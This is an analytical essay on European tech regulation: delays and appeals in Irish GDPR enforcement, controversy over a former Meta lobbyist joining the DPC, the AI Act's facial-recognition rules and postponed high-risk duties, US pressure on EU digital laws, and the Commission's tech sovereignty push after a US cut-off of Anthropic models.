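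The most recent large fine, €403 million against Google on 21 September 2026, followed an inquiry into location data, as Claffey (2026) reported in *Google fined €403m by Ireland's Data Protection Commission for GDPR breaches*. European consumer groups had complained about Google's location tracking in November 2018, and POLITICO's December 2019 article listed the case among those that were stuck. The Irish Times ran the headline *Google fine of more than €400m a win for data protection watchdogs* (2026), while Rudl (2026), writing for the German digital-rights site netzpolitik.org in *Nur 400 Millionen Strafe für Googles jahrelangen Rechtsbruch*, saw further proof of Ireland's enforcement problem. Both views are fair, since the fine was large but came nearly eight years after the complaints.

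Ireland collects fines slowly because a court must first confirm each one, and companies can appeal before that. In 2026, 13 of the 15 large investigations the DPC had concluded were in litigation, according to *New Irish Data Protection Commissioner Niamh Sweeney addresses scrutiny over her appointment* (Bracy, 2026).

Some of these cases raise basic legal questions. LinkedIn appealed against a €310 million fine from October 2024, and the High Court agreed to decide first what kind of appeal the law allows. It also had to decide whether a company may bring evidence that it never showed the DPC. The hearing took place in December 2025, more than seven years after the GDPR began to apply, so Dixon had some basis for describing the law as untested. The DPC is also not responsible for all the delay. In May 2025 it won a ruling against Meta, which had wanted to pause one of its appeals until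 the EU courts dealt with WhatsApp's case.

Niamh Sweeney, a current commissioner, argues that orders to change a product do more good than fines. She gives the example of Instagram and TikTok, which had to make under-18s' accounts private by default. But courts can suspend such orders too. In April 2025 the DPC fined TikTok €530 million and gave it six months to bring its transfers of European data to China into line with the law or stop them. TikTok said complying would cost billions of dollars, and in November the High Court suspended the order until it could hear the appeal. By June 2026 the DPC was reconsidering the ban after a court ruling, according to The Irish Times' *Data Protection Commission reconsidering TikTok data-transfer ban after court ruling* (2026).

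The unpaid fines still matter to the companies. The Irish Times reported that Meta's Irish business had set aside €4bn for data breach fines in its new accounts (*Meta’s Irish arm sets aside €4bn to deal with data breach fines*, 2026). A company normally sets money aside like this when it thinks it will probably have to pay.

### A former Meta lobbyist at the DPC

ICCL's 2021 report urged the government to appoint two more commissioners to work alongside Dixon. By October 2025 the DPC had three commissioners, but the newest was Sweeney, a former head of public policy for Facebook and WhatsApp. According to the Law Society of Ireland's *ICCL complains to EU about DPC appointment* (2025), ICCL complained to the European Commission, which replied that it had no power to act on such appointments. In EDRi's *Concerns Regarding the Independence of the Irish Data Protection Commission* (2025), campaign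 groups asked the European Commission to assess whether the DPC's independence was still secure.

The selection process also drew criticism. According to PYMNTS, POLITICO reported that the five-person panel included Leo Moore, a lawyer with close ties to the technology companies. The Irish Examiner's *'Outrage' as former tech giant lobbyist appointed to Data Protection Commission* reported that another candidate had lodged a complaint about a panel member's past work for such companies.

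A former colleague defended her in the Irish Examiner's *Big Tech defector Niamh Sweeney may be a vital asset*. Sweeney says that regulators need people who know the industry, and that she will stay out of decisions on Meta matters that arose while she worked there, from 2015 to 2021. Her recusal covers much of the conduct behind the older cases but seems to leave her free to rule on what Meta has done since. There is no evidence that she has softened any decision, but her appointment makes it harder for the DPC to rebut the charge that it is too close to the companies it regulates.

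### Changes to cross-border procedure

Dixon welcomed the EU's new procedural regulation, with its 15-month limit, as a partial answer to her complaint, but pointed out that it covers only cross-border cases and leaves some questions, such as which complaints a regulator must accept, to national law. The regulation would have made a real difference to the WhatsApp inquiry, where the DPC took two years to circulate a draft. It won't shorten the appeals that follow a decision, and those are now holding up most of the money.

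At the same event in May 2026, Herke Kranenborg, a European Commission lawyer speaking for himself, favoured a larger change. He agreed that the biggest cross-border cases should go straight to the European level instead of through the "very complicated, cumbersome" one-stop-shop. Ireland would then no longer lead the cases that Vinocur wrote about.

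## The AI Act, American pressure and Europe's dependence on foreign technology

Vinocur has said much less in public about artificial intelligence than about Ireland. His two directly relevant remarks are an answer about facial recognition in the 2019 Reddit session and a February 2025 post about American attacks on EU technology law.

### Facial recognition

A Reddit reader asked what the biggest problem in privacy law was. Vinocur, answering from the politico account, said it was "probably the use of facial recognition for mass surveillance". He said this was already basically a reality in the Uighur regions of China and was on its way to Europe and the United States. He mentioned a biometric database of non-EU travellers the EU was developing and the faces Facebook had stored from users' photos, and asked readers to imagine combining such data with a state's power to track people. He suggested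 a specific law requiring the deletion of biometric data after a set time.

He also said that no law stopped the authorities from collecting biometric data in a central database, which was an overstatement. A 2016 EU directive already allowed police to process such data only where strictly necessary, and required countries to set time limits for erasing it or reviewing the need to keep it. The traveller database, presumably the Entry/Exit System that began operating in October 2025, normally deletes a traveller's file three years after their last exit. But each new trip restarts the three years, so a frequent visitor's facial image could stay there indefinitely.

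The AI Act mostly restricts what people may do with facial recognition, and contains few rules on how long they may keep the data. Since February 2025 it has banned the police from using live facial recognition in public places, except to find missing people and victims of crimes such as abduction, prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or locate suspects in listed serious crimes. A country must pass its own law before its police can use these exceptions. A court or independent authority must approve each use in advance, though in an emergency the police can start first and apply for approval within 24 hours. The Act also bans anyone from building a face database by indiscriminately scraping images from the internet or security cameras.

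Searching recorded footage remains legal, but the Act classes it as high-risk, and police looking for a particular suspect generally need approval within 48 hours. If the authority refuses, they must stop and delete the data, which is the closest the Act comes to Vinocur's proposal. He had complained on Reddit of "huge exemptions for law enforcement", and the Act has a larger one for intelligence services. CFG's *Enforcement spotlight* (2026) notes that the Act leaves military and national security AI largely unregulated. The Act therefore deals with much of what worried him about ordinary policing, but it mostly doesn't cover surveillance that a government calls a matter of national security.

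### The February 2025 post

The bans had applied for barely two weeks when Vinocur wrote that Europe was "stuck with its tech rules". US Vice President JD Vance had just attacked those rules. He told an AI summit in Paris that European regulation could "kill a transformative industry just as it is taking off", Fortune (2025) reported. A few days later, at the Munich Security Conference, he accused Europeans of bullying and censoring social media companies, according to the ABA Journal.

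Vinocur wrote that Vance and others were "specifically targeting" the four laws, and that one law's author had admitted they had become a major irritant. He reported that the same person said withdrawing the laws would be "suicide". Vinocur added that enforcement "looks unlikely" and that the laws might be "lettre morte" (a dead letter).

The word "suicide" is clearly the source's. Vinocur didn't put "enforcement looks unlikely" in quotation marks, so it could be his own judgement or a paraphrase of the source. He did put "lettre morte" in quotation marks, but that may be only because the phrase is French. He didn't name the source or say which law that person had written. The safest reading is that he passed on the pessimism about enforcement and probably shared it.

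Vinocur was responding to another user's post, which predicted that the Trump administration would link technology rules to tariffs and to American protection.

This is his most recent known statement on the AI Act, though he may have returned to the subject in co-written editions of Brussels Playbook. POLITICO's *Brussels Playbook Podcast* covered AI fears and Europe's dependence on the American software company Palantir in 2026, but its episode list doesn't credit him with either. POLITICO's main articles on the June 2026 technology package carry Mathieu Pollet's byline.

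### Were the rules a dead letter?

The first decisions to contradict the post came about nine weeks later, in April 2025, when the European Commission fined Apple €500 million and Meta €200 million under the Digital Markets Act. In December it fined Elon Musk's platform X €120 million, the first penalty under the Digital Services Act, according to Axios' *Trump admin bars 5 Europeans* (2025). These were binding decisions of the kind Vinocur had found missing in Ireland.

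They were also cautious. The DMA allows fines of up to 10 percent of a company's worldwide turnover, and Apple's fine was well under 1 percent. The X decision covered X's paid verification badges, its advertising archive and researchers' access to data. The Commission's inquiry into illegal content remained open. Tech Policy Press' *White House censorship grievance fantasy kicks into high gear* argued that none of the violations concerned speech.

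Washington treated the fine as censorship anyway. Later that month it barred five Europeans from the United States, including Thierry Breton, the former commissioner whom an American official called "a mastermind of the Digital Services Act". French president Emmanuel Macron called the ban coercion, Euronews (2025) reported.

The trade pressure that the other user predicted also came, and it made enforcement harder but did not stop it. The Atlantic Council notes that the EU and the United States reached a trade deal in July 2025 that did little on digital issues, and that within weeks President Trump was threatening more tariffs on countries with digital taxes and platform laws. In March 2026 the American ambassador to the EU was still asking for talks on the subject, according to Steptoe's *The EU’s upcoming tech sovereignty regulations could further disrupt US-EU trade negotiations*.

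The AI Act fits the post better. Its heavy duties on high-risk systems were due to apply in August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed an "omnibus" law that would postpone most of them until December 2027 at the latest, and those for AI built into regulated products until August 2028. One round of negotiations failed. Before the next, in May, Agence Europe's *AI omnibus* reported that the responsible commissioner was "very confident" of a deal. The Advertising Information Group's *AIG Newsletter 6 July 2026* (2026) reported that the Council, which represents the national governments, had formally adopted the law by early July. The high-risk rules include the conditions on searching recorded footage for faces, so the delay affects the issue Vinocur raised in 2019.

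Europeans had their own reasons for this, apart from pressure from Vance. The technical standards that companies need in order to comply were late, and European firms had asked for more time. PISM, a Polish research institute, says the omnibus weakened the Act, and lists Poland and Denmark among the governments that favour deregulation. At the Paris summit where Vance spoke, Commission president von der Leyen had promised to cut red tape.

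On 2 August 2026 the Commission gained new powers over general-purpose AI models, the kind behind chatbots. It can now demand documents, test a model, order a company to withdraw it from the European market, and fine the company up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models already on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. No fine under these powers is publicly known, but they are only four months old, so that doesn't mean much yet. Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned in September whether the EU could restrain AI as von der Leyen had pledged. The Commission will face a harder test if it wants to withdraw an American model that European companies depend on.

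Observers disagree about whether Europe has stuck to its digital rules or retreated from them. The Consumer Choice Center's *The State of Europe’s Tech Policy One Year After JD Vance’s Reckoning*, from an advocacy group that opposes much of this regulation, says Europe has doubled down on it. Verfassungsblog's *European AI FOMO* (2026) accuses the Commission of sacrificing its digital laws to AI hype. Each view has some support, because the Commission fined American companies under the older laws while postponing much of the newest one. Vinocur's post was wrong to group all four laws together.

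### Enforce the rules or loosen them?

Less than two weeks after Vinocur asked what Europe should do, Riekeles (2025) argued in *Doubling down, not backing down* that any company that wants to operate in the EU must follow its law, and that giving way under threat would invite more threats. *EU Dependence on U.S. Technology* (2026), from the Spanish research foundation Funcas, calls the AI Act delay understandable but says that announcing strict rules and then postponing them makes the EU less credible without giving it the scale or capital it lacks.

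The argument for loosening the rules is that they also burden European companies, which are least able to bear it while they are behind. *The European Union Changes Course on Digital Legislation* (MacCarthy and Propp, 2025) describes how the Commission spent a decade building these laws in the belief that stable rules would encourage growth, and then proposed changing both the AI Act and the GDPR. The privacy changes have moved more slowly. In July 2026 two parliamentary committees published a draft report that backed simplification but sought to keep strong data protection safeguards.

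Funcas seems right that a delay can't fix a shortage of capital or computing power, though it may save small companies some paperwork. Enforcement can't fix the shortage either. A fine on Apple or X may protect European users, but they will still depend on an American product.

### Building European suppliers

Vinocur's post didn't mention this option, which has since become the Commission's main project. On 3 June 2026 the Commission proposed a package on tech sovereignty, meaning less dependence on foreign suppliers. According to Commission figures reported in Pollet's *EU plots long game against US digital supremacy* (2026), EU countries spend €264 billion a year on American technology. The package would direct public money towards European products, speed up permits for data centres and revise the EU's law on computer chips. It also aims to triple the EU's data-centre capacity by 2035,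 according to *Silicon and Strategy* (2026), a podcast by the law firm Skadden.

Its central law, the Cloud and AI Development Act, would make governments assess every digital service they rely on for foreign control, access to sensitive data and the risk of disruption. They would then have a year to choose a level of protection for each public sector and buy accordingly, unless they could show that the cost was disproportionate. The strictest of the four levels would exclude all foreign technology. The Commission expects that level to apply to about 1 percent of public services.

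That figure is modest for a plan about independence, and the reasons are political. Pollet (2026) reported in *How Trump Supercharged the EU’s Tech Independence Push* that Trump's threats towards Greenland and his sanctions on International Criminal Court officials had won over governments that used to dismiss tech independence as French protectionism. They still disagreed about what to do, and the Commission didn't want to endanger the trade deal. Denmark, for example, favours lighter regulation but has also become more willing to support European suppliers.

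Nine days after the Commission presented the package, the American government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful AI models. Nolan (2026), in *The shutdown of Anthropic’s Mythos model sparks a global scramble*, described it as the first effective use of a "kill switch" that Europeans had feared. IAPP's *The Anthropic episode* disputes the label and treats the affair as a security problem. It cites a report that some of the officials involved later thought the document behind the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had the same capabilities. Washington's motive matters for diplomacy, but the effect on a European hospital or bank that loses a service is the same whatever the motive. Dinzeo (2026), in *EU tech head pitches digital sovereignty as allied interdependence, not US break*, reports that Roberto Viola, the Commission's senior technology official, presented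 sovereignty as trusted cooperation with the United States but warned that such limits on access could harden Europe's position.

The Commission's law would give some protection against a repeat in the most sensitive services, but it would not by itself give Europe a model as good as the ones it lost. Alex Petropoulos of the Arq Foundation told WIRED Greece that Europe has 5 percent of the world's AI computing power and the United States 80 percent (*Άλεξ Πετρόπουλος*, 2026). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *A Nobel laureate and a former EU commissioner* that a group including the economist Philippe Aghion and the former commissioner Margrethe Vestager wants Europe to have 15 percent by 2030. If the world's total doubled by then, Europe would need six times what it has now. Tripling data-centre capacity by 2035 is a much less ambitious goal, and would leave Europe's share unchanged if everyone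 else tripled theirs.

The Commission is also putting less new money into AI than its announcements suggest. Open Future's *Private Investors are Steering Europe's AI Race* (2026) found that it assembles its headline sums from funds it has already committed, such as the €1 billion for AI adoption that it advertised in April. Stanciuc's *EU leaders meet in Dublin for the bloc's first AI summit* (2026) reported that the plan for "gigafactories", very large computing centres for training AI, had stalled by the time of the November summit.

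Some economists and lawyers doubt that Europe should try to catch up at all. Bruegel (2026), a Brussels think tank, published an argument that Europe would gain most from regulating AI well and adopting the best models available, wherever they come from. In May, Barczentewicz (2026) warned in *Build AI, Don't Block Access* that the gap between the leading models and the next best was widening, so Europe would lose a lot by shutting out foreign ones. Both pieces appeared before the June cut-off. Europe would still lose by excluding foreign models, but anyone who recommends relying on American ones now has to explain what happens when Washington withdraws them.

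Chinese models offer a partial way around that problem. Many are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them on their own machines, where a foreign government can't switch them off. The EU's cybersecurity agency and the Commission's research centre are testing them alongside American and European systems, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *ENISA and the JRC confirm tests of Chinese open-weight AI models*. A downloaded model may still have security flaws or give politically slanted answers, and Europe would depend on Chinese companies for the next version.
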